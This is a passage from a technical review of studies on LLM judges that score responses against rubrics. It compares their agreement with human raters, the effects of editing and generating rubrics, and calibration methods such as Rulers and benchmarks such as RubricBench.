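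In the exam study, the judge agreed with each of the two reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other. When it erred, it usually accepted a criterion that the reviewers rejected. The sample covers only 11 exam questions, and the team had refined the judge's prompt by studying its disagreements with people. If those disagreements came from the same sample, the kappas are too high.

The mathematical criteria often name an exact result, such as expanding a product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy). This leaves little doubt about whether a solution meets them, which may help explain the kappa of 0.76. The rubrics also include penalties for known mistakes, and as in Autorubric, the judge answers "yes" when a solution makes the mistake.

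For the research plans, by contrast, the judges agreed with the majority of three experts 89% to 98% of the time when that majority rejected a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it accepted one. The published figures imply that the experts accepted about 84% of the criteria for plans from the trained model, so a judge that accepted every criterion would have matched them about 84% of the time. The best real judge matched them 53% of the time.

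The experts may have caused much of this gap. Their instructions were to reject a criterion if the relevant part of the plan had any weakness, but Goel and colleagues found that the experts usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. The judges may have followed the written standard more closely than the experts did. Whether the judges were wrong depends on whether the correct standard is the written one or the experts' practice, which can't be determined from a low kappa.

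The design also made disagreement likely, because each yes-or-no verdict covered many requirements. A judge could accept a criterion only after finding no violation of seven guidelines, which included being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. In a larger comparison of three judges, kappa between pairs was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan handled everything in the criterion, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it justified its approach.

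### Where judges misapply criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,486 yes-or-no verdicts on whether a response follows one part of an instruction. People wrote or checked all the criteria, but models produced most of the reference labels. Four judges first assessed each response against its whole checklist, and the team kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then assessed these criteria one at a time. Those on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the rest, two further models reviewed the arguments, and the criteria on which both reached the same verdict became the Hard set. People agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels, with a kappa of 0.70.

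GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was 84% on the Easy set but only 56% on the Hard set, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56% on the Hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 85%, but it was one of the two models used to decide the Hard labels, which gave it an advantage. The other, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74%.

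Judging each criterion in a separate call worked better than judging the whole checklist at once. When the models explained each verdict before giving it, GPT-4.1 scored 82% with separate calls and 70% with the checklist, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% and 70% respectively. However, the benchmark favours separate calls, because its Easy labels are verdicts from separate calls.

A second test by Pan and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs no labels. Three judges scored the same responses. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% with the checklist and no explanations, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and explanations.

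Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types and named five that judges often misapply: staying on topic, format, general quality, completing the task and keeping to a role. The differences in accuracy between types are modest and vary between judges. On task completion, o3-mini scored 9 points below its overall accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b scored slightly above its own. On format, o3-mini scored above its overall accuracy and GPT-4o scored below its own. GPT-4o was least accurate on the order of items, at 61%.

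Several of these types, like "stays in character", lack a clear boundary, so better wording might help, but a program can often check format without a judge. In ResearchRubrics, judges and people disagreed somewhat more often about how responses used references and synthesized information. They disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than about optional ones.

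## Editing a rubric and measuring agreement again

A judge that agrees with people under a good rubric might also have agreed with them under a poor one, or with no rubric. To find out how the rubric's wording affects agreement, researchers keep the judge, the responses and the human labels the same, change the rubric, and measure agreement again.

In 2024, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* by varying how much of the rubric the judge saw. They used eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to problems, which people had scored on 34 criteria. In the simplest prompt, they asked the judge only to rate the response's quality from 1 to 5. In another, they also named a criterion, such as "logicality". In the most detailed one, they also defined the criterion and described each score. For example, a 3 for logicality meant that the story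 "roughly makes sense". The table shows the average linear correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores.

| Judge | Quality only | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

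Naming the criterion raised the correlation by about 0.04 on average, while describing it in full added less than 0.02. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, gained almost nothing from the description.

These judges are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the model is that a judge can infer much of the standard for a familiar quality like fluency from its name alone. The full rubric helped more with stories, where the criteria included empathy and surprise, and it raised the average correlation on one set of stories from 0.27 to 0.34.

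Murugadoss and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and uses no instructions. Ordinary, well-formed prose has a low perplexity. For fluency, perplexity tracked the human scores better (0.43) than judges with the full rubric (0.31). A judge could therefore match people on fluency just by favouring text like its training data, so its agreement with them would be weak evidence that it had followed the rubric.

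### When the judge cannot guess the standard

The rubric mattered more in a later test with more specific criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with criteria written separately for individual tasks. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.666 with both the criteria and a reference answer, 0.638 with only the criteria, 0.591 with only the reference answer, and 0.487 with neither.

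Removing the criteria therefore lowered agreement by 0.075 when the judge had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 70B, the drops were 0.086 and 0.235. The judges could apparently infer some of the criteria from the reference answer.

The loss would have been easy to miss without human labels. Yamauchi and colleagues ran the judge five times on each response, and GPT-4o's agreement with itself was almost the same with the criteria (0.908) as without them (0.909).

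More detail did not always help. In the same study, describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score 12,100 essays from an English test with the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or no rubric. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts more closely when given a rubric, but they did practically as well with the summary as with the original.

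Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate as the rubric grew, because it gave higher scores. Yoshida measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises such a shift, so the longer rubric may have made Gemini more lenient without making it worse at telling strong essays from weak ones. A rank correlation would have helped to show whether it also got worse at that, but the paper doesn't report one.

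### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several other edits with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. In one task, the judges scored school essays. One group of human raters had given each essay a holistic score, and another had given it analytic scores for qualities such as ideas, organisation and word choice. In the other task, the judges assessed how well 250 responses followed their instructions. Experts had scored each response as a whole from 1 to 5 and had also checked it against a list of yes-or-no questions.

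Huynh and colleagues put the analytic criteria either all in one call or each in a separate call. They also tried an edited version of the separate calls, adding three scored examples (one high, one medium and one low) and, for the essays, background on the task and on how the human raters worked. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge and the human labels, with results for two of the essay criteria.

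| Task | Judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: ideas | GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.552 |
| Essays: word choice | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essays: ideas | Llama | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Essays: word choice | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

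If there were no ties, the rise from 0.474 to 0.552 would mean that GPT-4o put about 78 of every 100 pairs of essays in the same order as the human raters, up from 74. The edit did not help Llama on ideas, perhaps because Llama already matched the raters as well as GPT-4o did after the edit. On word choice, the edit significantly reduced Llama's agreement with the raters. These figures are for one of the three essay assignments in the study. On the other two, the edit improved GPT-4o on every criterion but changed Llama's tau by less than 0.02.

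On instruction following, the number of calls mattered far more than the examples. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". The examples may have helped little because their questions differed from the ones the judges had to answer.

Huynh and colleagues also compared holistic with analytic rubrics, and neither was consistently better. On the second essay assignment, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores (tau) was 0.695 for overall quality and 0.627 to 0.673 for the four separate qualities. However, each figure is based on a different set of human scores, and some qualities may be harder to agree on than others.

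### Why the combined edit has no single explanation

The edited version differs from the single call by using separate calls, examples and added context. It differs from the unedited separate calls in both the examples and the context, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples on GPT-4o from that of the context.

For the assignment in the table, the context explains that the essays are first drafts by eighth-grade students and that experts picked sample essays to guide the raters. It also instructs the judge to overlook errors that the student could have corrected in a revision. That instruction makes sense for judging ideas but conflicts with "conventions", a criterion that covers spelling and punctuation. If the team used the same context for every criterion, as its published template suggests, the instruction should have lowered agreement on conventions. Yet GPT-4o's tau on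 that criterion rose from 0.362 to 0.472 after the edit. The examples may have outweighed the bad instruction, or GPT-4o may have ignored it.

Testing two more versions, one with only the examples and one with only the context, would separate their effects. This matters because scored examples require human labels, whereas a developer can often copy the context from the instructions for human raters.

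An edit can also make judges agree more with each other while one of them agrees less with people. On word choice, the edit raised Kendall's tau between GPT-4o and Llama from 0.616 to 0.639, but Llama's agreement with the human raters fell, which a developer without human labels would not have seen.

### Clarifying the clauses that divide judges

Agreement between judges is an appealing guide to editing because measuring it takes no human effort. If judges disagree about a clause, the clause may be unclear, and a clearer version might make them agree more with each other and with people. Han and Kim (2026) tested both parts of this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

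Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with human labels:

- SummEval: 400 news summaries, which experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance.
- HealthBench: 1,000 cases in which physicians decided whether a medical reply met a criterion.
- USR: 360 replies from conversations, which annotators scored on six qualities.

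The editing procedure had four steps, none of which used the human labels:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into single clauses. With HealthBench's 34 criteria, which stayed as they were, this gave 75 clauses.
2. All five judges applied the clauses to about a fifth of the data. Five judges form ten pairs, and the disagreement rate of a clause was the share of pairs with different verdicts.
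3. For each quality, a fixed rule selected the clauses with the highest disagreement rates, up to half of the clauses and never more than five.
4. Opus rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the cases that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave. Where the judges had unanimously passed some cases and failed others, up to two pairs of these became examples.

Opus rewrote 23 clauses this way. As a control, Han and Kim randomly drew another 23 clauses from those the rule had not selected and had Opus edit them with the same prompt. The control is needed because adding examples can raise agreement whichever clause they are added to, as Sharma and colleagues' results for ResearchRubrics suggest.

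The judges then scored the rest of the data with each version of the rubric. Before this, Han and Kim had recorded their hypotheses and tests in a version-control system, which keeps a dated history of every change. This makes it harder to choose the tests after seeing the results, though it is a weaker safeguard than registering the study with an outside body. They had decided to count a rise in agreement among judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

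The table shows the nine main comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. The measure of agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rho for USR.

| Dataset | Among judges: edited minus original | With people: edited minus original | Among judges: edited minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
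| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, clarifying the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits left it at 0.572, so it mattered which clauses Opus edited. The judges did not come detectably closer to the experts, though. No comparison on HealthBench or USR met the standard for an effect.

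### What the intervals leave open

For SummEval, the interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from a loss of 0.037 to a gain of 0.021. If there were no ties, that would range from about two fewer to about one more of every 100 pairs of summaries in the experts' order. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small gain or loss is possible. Han and Kim note that they did not run equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter, so their result does not show that nothing changed.

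Han and Kim did not report a decrease in agreement with physicians on HealthBench, even though the interval for the change lies entirely below zero. With nine comparisons, one such result can easily occur by chance, and correcting for this gave a p-value of 0.155. The same correction gave a p-value of 0.070 for the rise in agreement among judges on USR, and the rise itself was also smaller than the 0.05 they required.

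The HealthBench test was also weak. Opus edited only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to just 15% of the cases, so even a large effect on those cases would barely have changed the overall figure. None of the five had examples attached, because the judges had not been unanimous on suitable cases.

Agreement with people was lower after the edits to contested clauses than after the control edits on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. All three intervals include zero, though the one for SummEval barely does, so this is only weak evidence that clarifying contested clauses can do harm.

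On SummEval, agreement rose both among the three Claude judges, whose average weighted kappa went from 0.707 to 0.757, and among the three small judges, each from a different company, whose average went from 0.578 to 0.654. The gain was therefore not limited to Claude models, although the editor was also a Claude model and might have written clauses that suit how Claude models interpret text.

Han and Kim also had Opus rewrite each SummEval and USR rubric as a whole, and each HealthBench criterion separately, without any information about disagreement. The rewrites changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Sharma and colleagues had found a large loss when a model expanded criteria, but Han and Kim's prompt prohibited new requirements, which may explain why their rewrites didn't cause a similar loss.

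### How a clearer clause can fix the wrong interpretation

Suppose the shop wants its chatbot to offer customers an alternative when it refuses a return. The criterion is "Offers an alternative", and three judges apply it to 20 refusals. Ten of these offer an exchange or a repair, and the manager and all three judges accept them. The other ten only suggest that the customer sell the lamp or give it away. The manager rejects these because she meant an alternative the shop itself would provide. Two judges accept them and one rejects them.

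A model now clarifies the criterion. There are two ways to do so:

| Criterion | Pairs of judges that agree | Judges' verdicts that match the manager's |
|---|---|---|
| "Offers an alternative" | 67% | 67% |
| "Offers an alternative. Any practical suggestion counts." | 100% | 50% |
| "Offers an alternative that the shop provides." | 100% | 100% |

Both edits make the criterion clearer and produce perfect agreement among the judges, but only one matches what the manager meant. The model that edits the criterion is given the judges' reasons but not the manager's, so it has no basis for choosing the right edit. If it follows the majority of the judges, it will choose the wrong one.

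The example also shows a limit of Han and Kim's main tests, which compare people's verdicts with the panel's average or majority verdict. In the shop, the majority accepts all 20 replies before and after the wrong edit, so its agreement with the manager stays at 50%. Only the third judge's verdicts show the harm. A majority verdict could also hide a helpful edit if the edit corrected only judges whom the others already outvoted. The published results are therefore less informative for a developer who relies on a single judge.

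Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. In the shop example, the manager could decide what the unclear clause should mean by looking at one of the ten disputed replies.

Some confusing clauses have only one reasonable interpretation, and a developer can repair those without new labels. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim tested it on an invented reply that did nothing but ask for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply failed the criterion, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. The criterion was clear, but its negative wording apparently made the two verdicts easy to mix up.

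### Predicting verdicts without the response

Researchers who compare edited rubrics assume that the judge checks each response against the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assess four models' replies to HealthBench conversations. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion, without the response.

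The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the replies, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The verdict can therefore often be predicted from the text of the criterion. For example, criteria that the judge rejected tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

This could happen even if the judge takes the replies into account and the wording doesn't bias it, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every reply from the shop's chatbot would meet "Is written in English", and few would meet "States the deadline, the receipt rule and every exception for sale items", so even a perfect judge's verdicts on these two would be easy to predict. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be one way to check. If it predicted those equally well, the difficulty of the criteria would be enough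 to explain the result.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further experiments. In the first, another model wrote two replies for each of about 500 criteria, one intended to meet the criterion and one intended to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of the pairs, gave both replies the same verdict in 44%, and got both wrong in 18%. Random guessing would give 25%, 50% and 25% respectively, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed replies may have contributed to the judge's errors.

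The second experiment kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of the replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. Most of the time, the judge answered "no" to both versions, which can be correct. If one criterion is "Recommends an exchange" and its reverse is "Recommends against an exchange", a reply that doesn't mention exchanges fails both. The experiment with paired replies is therefore better evidence that this judge often fails to check the reply properly. It involved only one small judge from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the larger models that developers now use.

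### A locked checklist with quotations and calibration

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system called Rulers that changes both the form of the rubric and what happens after the judge has applied it. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under a few traits such as "organisation" and "language". The system then locks the checklist and uses it unchanged for every text, so the judge doesn't have to reinterpret the original rubric each time. The checklist's interpretation of the rubric is therefore consistent, though it may still be wrong.

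The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes passages from the text as evidence. A program checks that each quotation appears at the location the judge gives. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the mark.

Each trait's score is then the sum of its marks divided by the highest possible total. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, its score is 6/10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

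The last stage is calibration, which adjusts the scores to match the way people use the scale. Rulers fits a formula to 200 human-scored texts to predict the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals. It then adjusts the predictions so that high and low scores are about as common as they are among human raters. In one published example, an essay's trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 averaged 3.5, and its calibrated score was 4, the same as the human score.

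The human labels therefore affect the final score but not the text of the checklist. In this respect, Rulers is more like a trained judge than a learned rubric, because part of its standard is in the fitted formula.

Hong and colleagues tested Rulers on four datasets. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In direct scoring, the judge reads the original rubric and gives one score.

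| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibrating the direct scores produced about a third of the improvement on the two essay datasets and more than half on the other two. When Llama models judged the summaries, another checklist method, CheckEval, agreed with people better than Rulers did, even though CheckEval was not calibrated.

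Some of the remaining improvement may come from extra inputs to the calibration formula rather than from the checklist and the quotations. In the published example, the formula for Rulers uses the essay's length and the judge's confidence as well as the judge's score, while the formula for direct scoring uses only the score. Human raters often give longer essays higher marks, so length alone could explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would give both formulas the same extra inputs.

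Hong and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Agreement fell on all four datasets when they removed the locking, the quotations or the final adjustment of the score distribution. Many of these drops were small compared with their uncertainty. On the argumentative essays, for example, removing the quotations lowered kappa from 0.71 to 0.68, and the lower figure had a standard error of 0.04. The version without the final adjustment still used the formula fitted to human scores, so the experiments don't show how well the checklist and quotations work without any human labels.

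Calibration can correct for a judge that is consistently too generous, but not for a misunderstanding of the rubric. After the wrong edit to the shop's criterion, the judges accept all 20 refusals, so no adjustment to their verdicts can separate the ten replies the manager accepts from the ten she rejects. To separate them, the shop would have to use her labels to change the criterion.

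## No rubric, a model's rubric or a person's rubric: RubricBench

Han and Kim started from human-written rubrics. Many developers have none, and ask a model to write one for each task. *RubricBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well this works. It has 1,147 preference pairs, each with a rubric written by a person, so the same judge can assess the same pair with no rubric, a rubric it wrote itself, or the human one.

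The pairs come from existing public datasets and cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, code, and safety. The team picked hard pairs. In many, the worse response looks better because it is longer, more neatly formatted or backed by plausible but faulty reasoning. Experts then wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the two responses.

### One judge, three sources of rubric

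A judge that writes its own rubric sees only the instruction at first and produces a checklist from it. It then marks both responses on each item, explains its choice and names a winner. A judge given a human rubric skips the first step. The table shows how often seven judges picked the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
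| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The human rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. Only the rubric changes between those two columns, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study. The procedure also changes between the first two columns, because a judge without a rubric compares the responses freely instead of item by item.

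DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it usually preferred the worse response. The five judges that started above 50% gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points. With 1,147 pairs, an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest of these gains could be noise.

A later experiment casts doubt on even these small gains. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own prompts to run five judges on the same pairs. The judges averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. Two judges improved and three got worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points higher than in the original study, so the choice of prompt can matter more than whether a judge writes itself a rubric. The advantage of the human rubrics held up much better.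 GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them and 59.0% with its own.

FARE, the judge with the numbered rules, scored 54.5% without a supplied rubric, better than DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini but slightly worse than Gemini-3-Flash. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B, the model that the larger FARE judge was trained from, scored 55.3%. The two scores come from different experiments, but there is no sign in them that FARE's training helped with these pairs overall. It may have helped on safety, where FARE scored about 64% and judges using their own rubrics scored 25% to 39%.

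### A checklist that rewards a false claim

One user asked for generic Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". This isn't realistic, because SQL allows too many kinds of query. One response gave a partial converter and claimed it handled everything. The other explained the problem, defined a subset of queries it could support and gave code for those.

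The human rubric required a response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, to state what it supports and excludes, and to implement the supported part. The generated rubric required a particular software library and program structure, neither of which the user had asked for. It also treated "all the cases" as a requirement. The judge using the generated rubric accepted a response that falsely claimed to be complete and rejected the honest response for being incomplete.

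Another user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing interest rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it rewarded a response that assumed a rate of 3%.

In both cases, the model wrote a rubric for carrying out the instruction, with no criterion for whether the task could be done as stated. Failing to question the instruction is more serious when a user requests something harmful. For a request for explicit content about a real person, the generated checklist included a check that the response supplied the details, whereas the human rubric required a refusal. With human rubrics, accuracy on the safety pairs rose to between 89% and 95%.

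To measure such faults, Zhou and colleagues had a model compare the generated criteria from five methods with the human ones.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria it found | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

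Even the longest rubrics left out about half of what the experts had asked for. CheckEval's rubrics covered the most, perhaps because the method starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

### Unmatched criteria are not always wrong

The paper calls the last column of the table a "hallucination rate", which is too strong. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject practically the same responses as a human one. Suppose the shop's manager writes "States that returns close after 30 days" and a model writes "States every condition for a return". The model's criterion is broader, so it does not match, but it would still catch a reply that omits the deadline. People also checked 200 of the matching decisions and agreed with only 79%.

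A generated rubric can also have unmatched criteria simply because it is longer than the human one. If the human rubric has 5 criteria and the generated one has 15, then 10 of the 15 (67%) would be unmatched even if the generated rubric included all 5 human criteria, once each.

A more direct check suggests that fewer of the generated criteria were useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for its instruction, from 1 (invented or irrelevant) to 5 (essential). It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. A model may overrate criteria that resemble what it would write, but the gap between 18% and roughly 70% is large. The missing criteria probably did more harm than the superfluous ones.

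Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, give another reason not to treat the human criteria as the correct ones. They looked for generated checklist items that did not bring a judge closer to human scores, and found that many overlapped with items people had written. They suggest that the human scores were inconsistent. People may also list a requirement and then give it little weight when they score.

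Their results for generated checklists were more favourable than those on RubricBench. On 885 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark with many pairs designed to mislead judges, six of the eight judges did better with each of the six types of generated checklist than with none. The benefits were inconsistent when judges scored single responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists and seven of the eight judges were smaller models, so most of the judges had help from a stronger model, unlike a judge that writes its own rubric.

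### More samples and more revisions

On RubricBench, having the model write more rubrics or revise them did not close the gap. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Over successive rounds of refinement, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%.

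More human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria chosen at random from the human rubric and 85.3% with eight. Even the score with two was far above its score with any number of generated criteria.

Rubricon, the generation pipeline described at the start, did little better on this benchmark. Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the two responses' scores differed by more than 0.10, which left out about half. In the rest, Rubricon's rubrics gave the preferred response the higher score 59.8% of the time. Five other generators scored between 52.4% and 59.3%, and the best of them was a general-purpose agent with no set method for building its rubric.

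Refinement helped more on four other benchmarks with expert rubrics, where two rounds of adding and removing criteria raised the average rank correlation between scores from the generated and expert rubrics from 0.364 to 0.428. The pipeline relies partly on the assumption that a stronger model's responses are better than a weaker model's, and it removes criteria that the weaker model passes more often. Comparing the two models would not reveal a mistake they both make, such as treating an infeasible request as feasible. This may be one reason refinement helped so little on RubricBench.

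The models in these experiments wrote the rubrics without access to human preferences. Sun and colleagues reached 82.8% on RubricBench with criteria learned from other preference pairs. A later section covers this approach.

### Errors with a correct rubric

Even with human rubrics, the judges chose the wrong response in at least 15% of pairs. To find out whether the rubrics or the judges caused these errors, the RubricBench team had two annotators judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

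| | Human rubric | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People also did badly when they had to follow the generated rubrics, so weak judges were not the only cause of the low accuracy. But nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how much the human rubrics helped people or how much the generated ones misled them. The nine-point gap between people and Gemini when both used the human rubrics suggests that Gemini misapplied some of them, although 100 pairs is a small sample.

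In the paper's first example of this, a user needed code to keep randomly placed planets apart, and the rubric required a complete replacement for one function. Only response A provided one. The judge found that response B failed this mandatory requirement, but chose B anyway for its better diagnosis of the problem, which was optional.

In the second example, a user wanted a screenplay about a quarterback, and the rubric required screenplay format and a real quarterback from the NFL (the US professional football league). Response A was a screenplay about an invented player. Response B named a real player but placed him in college football, and it was not a screenplay. The judge marked both as failing the NFL requirement, then chose A because it met four of the five items. It counted the items without weighting them by importance.

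In the third, two responses with advice on drinking water both met every criterion. The judge broke the tie by choosing B because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", which was not one of the criteria.

The judging prompt made such errors more likely. It told the judge to use nothing but the checklist and to answer A or B, but it had no rule for turning the verdicts on single items into a winner. With the water advice, the judge could not obey the whole prompt. Three ordered rules would fill this gap:

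1. Go through the mandatory criteria in the order listed, and choose the response that meets the first one on which the two differ.
2. If they do not differ on any mandatory criterion, choose the response that meets more of the optional ones.
3. If they are still level, return a tie.

| Example | What the judge did | Verdict under the ordered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | Traded a mandatory item for a better explanation | A, by rule 1 |
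| Quarterback | Counted items | A, by rule 1 |
| Drinking water | Invented a criterion | Tie, by rule 3 |

Ordered rules make the judge apply priorities consistently, but a person still has to supply the right priorities, as the quarterback example shows. Both responses fail the NFL requirement, so A wins on the screenplay format whichever criterion comes first, just as it did when the judge counted. Yet the paper classes the judge's verdict as an error, so people presumably preferred B. For B to win, the rubric would need a separate criterion for naming a real player, ranked above the format.

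If the system must name a winner, rule 3 could instead give a fallback, such as choosing the response that answers the question more directly.

Nobody has tested these rules on RubricBench, and a judge might ignore them as it ignored the mandatory item in the planets example. It is safer to have the judge mark each criterion and a program apply the rules. In the planets example, the judge marked the criterion correctly but then picked the wrong winner, so a program would have chosen A. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case in which two pieces of Python code tied on the first six criteria and A was slightly better on the seventh, but the judge named B the winner. But a program cannot correct a criterion that the judge marked wrongly.

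Some of the remaining errors had causes other than the judge. Sun and colleagues found that some human rubrics were weak. One judgment of a story depended on whether the response named a specific breakfast item. In another case, a user wanted a polite email with a simple message, and the human rubric favoured a long reply with extra topics over a short one that met the request. They also examined 42 pairs that their judge got wrong with both the human rubrics and their learned criteria. They attributed 18 to personal taste, 19 to the judge's limited ability and 5 to probable mistakes in the labels.

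### Would ordinary pairs show the same gap?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to good judging is writing the rubric, not applying it. Their evidence is strong for the pairs in their benchmark, but they chose those pairs to mislead judges that rely on appearance, so accuracy without a rubric is low and has a lot of room to improve.

Rubrics have much less room to improve accuracy on other benchmarks. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric across 12 tests from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so even a perfect rubric could add only 13 points. On RubricBench, the human rubrics added 28 to 33 points for the same model. Some of the 12 tests contain difficult pairs, so there may be even less room for improvement in everyday use.

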